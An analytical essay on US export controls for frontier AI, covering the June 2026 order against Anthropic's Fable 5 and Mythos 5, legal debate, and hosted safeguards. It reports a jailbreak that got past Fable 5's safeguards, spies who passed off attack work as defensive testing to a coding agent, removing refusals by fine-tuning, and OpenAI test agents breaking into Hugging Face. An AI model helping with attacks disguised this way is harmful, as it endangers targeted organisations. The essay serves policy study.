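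Open-weight models are also improving quickly. In March 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model had completed a realistic simulated attack on a company from start to finish. By late July, an open-weight model had completed one.

Controlling the strongest closed models therefore gives defenders more time, probably months rather than years. Those months help a lot with software, because defenders can use the strongest model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. They help less against a new virus, because a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a software update.

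For specialised biology models, there may be no lead to protect. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data, as the makers of the genetic model Evo 2 did with viruses that infect people. But other researchers later used extra training to give the model a modest ability with those viruses.

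### Are weights more like encryption or centrifuges?

Woodward and Rogoyski compare open-weight models with encryption in the 1990s, when American export controls failed against software that people could copy and share at almost no cost. The comparison fits weights that someone has already published or stolen, but it is misleading about how people get weights in the first place.

| | Encryption program | Centrifuge rotor | Weights of a leading model |
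|---|---|---|---|
| Making the first one | A skilled programmer | Special steel and rare skill | Thousands of advanced chips for months |
| Making another | Almost free | Nearly as hard as the first | Almost free |
| Using it | Any computer | A plant with many other parts | Dozens of advanced chips for the largest models |

In the 1990s, a programmer with a textbook could write strong encryption at home, but a textbook on AI isn't enough to build a leading model, just as Khan's designs weren't enough to give Libya rotors. As long as only a few companies have the weights, guarding them protects something outsiders can't easily make.

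Someone who steals a model still needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, which takes less than 40 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. But an H100 chip has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 35 chips. This is a small obstacle for a lone attacker, since many companies rent out chips by the hour.

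Weights are therefore like centrifuge rotors until the first copy gets out, and like encryption afterwards. A government that wants to control them has to act before they are published or stolen, through security rules for developers and limits on chips. The leaks described earlier weaken the chip limits, but they can still keep some developers from training a model that rivals the best ones.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

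The 2025 rule put no new restrictions on people who used a model through an API, but the Trump administration restricted such use in June 2026.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers could let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The other, Claude Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and was available to only a few trusted partners, for defending computer systems.

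At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, explained that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

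Officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

On June 15, Anthropic's technical staff were due to meet Commerce officials. Freifeld, who had seen the letter, reported for Reuters that it warned of use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Bloomberg published the letter the next day. On June 18, members of Congress asked the department to explain its legal authority and method of evaluation in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued the government.

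On June 26, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials can vet a limited set of organisations far more easily than the public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic built a new filter. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. Public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

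The order failed the checking condition because Anthropic couldn't tell permitted users from forbidden ones and had to refuse them all. Anthropic might have done better with more notice. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship data. But a foreign spy could still borrow an American's account, as criminals do with bank accounts.

The order may also encourage other countries to look for ways around American control. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where the mere possibility that the United States would deny access to GPS led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

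### Two accounts of the danger

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no review across departments and said the law didn't require one.

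Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a program's code and fix its flaws. In tests for Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a predecessor of Kimi K3, found the same flaws. The Amazon report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it. If these results are right, anyone cut off from Fable 5 could have done the same work with another model, so the order did nothing to prevent this particular use.

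Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But it named the models, so others can repeat the comparison, whereas the June 12 letter contained no technical details to test.

The government's case is stronger if the jailbreak is treated as a warning that a more serious one could follow. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from abilities that Anthropic reserved for trusted partners. Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a "universal" jailbreak one day, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

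Even so, a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy for a faulty safeguard, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The new filter dealt with the fault more directly. Anthropic says the filter blocks the jailbreak in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

American export law covers technology as well as goods. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Whether the law applies to a chatbot's users depends on what the government is controlling, and Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

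The weights fit the law best, but customers never receive them. A control on weights alone would have affected only some of Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people the company needed to repair the fault.

The government could instead control particular answers. The law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. But the June letter named the two models and didn't specify any kind of answer.

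That leaves access to the running model, which is what the letter restricted. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access alone is not an export, because the rules require a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release, since it reveals nothing. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees the answer but not the weights or the code. Mayer Brown adds that BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

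The government's best reply may be to point to *distillation*, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. If answers can transfer much of a model's ability, selling access may amount to giving away the technology. The Harvard essay responds that people can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner the program as an export of this kind. The analogy is persuasive as a legal argument, but it doesn't reduce the danger of distillation.

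The order's scope is a separate problem, because one of the two provisions it relied on concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, while the order applied to every foreigner, including Canadians. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and may fit better.

The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to decide the case, but the threat of another order remains. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary scheme. OpenAI had already agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A power of doubtful legality can still influence a release, because a developer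 may lose more from a few weeks offline than from cooperating.

### What a host can stop when no supplier can

Controlling tools does little to prevent blackmail, fake images, or cyberattacks that need only an internet connection. But if the attacker uses a hosted model, the host can refuse the request.

Fable 5 has several layers of safeguards. Anthropic trained the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Separate, smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. When they block something, a weaker model handles the request instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that a jailbreak has to cross a wide margin before it reaches anything dangerous. The company also keeps customer data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse.

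These safeguards work best against attacks that take several dangerous steps. If an attack needs five answers that the classifiers should block, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance of getting all five is 1 in 100,000. A narrow jailbreak that guarantees one of the answers raises that chance only to 1 in 10,000. A universal jailbreak gets all five through, much as a single forged identity could defeat the checks on several tools.

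The record of hosted safeguards is mixed. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The spies had got Anthropic's coding agent to help by presenting the work as defensive security testing, and the agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The safeguards failed to stop the attack, but Anthropic could see it because it hosted the model. No host would have been monitoring the spies if they had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

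Hosting also lets a developer fix a model for every user at once. Anthropic's new filter applied to all Fable 5 users as soon as the model came back. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but an attacker can keep the old one. Someone with the weights can leave out the classifiers and use a little extra training to remove the model's tendency to refuse. Gomes points out that some hosts let customers train closed models further, which creates a similar weakness. A host therefore has to restrict or check that service.

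Gomes also argues that strict limits on access drive people to models that nobody supervises. This harms honest users, and the June order probably harmed some of them in this way. The limits still partly succeed against attackers, as long as the unsupervised model is worse at the task. Gomes's argument will become stronger if open-weight models catch up.

Rules on customers and publication also don't cover what developers do with their own models. In July, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards in the company's own tests broke into Hugging Face. Neither a ban on releasing the weights nor a check on customers would have stopped them, because OpenAI was both the host and the user.
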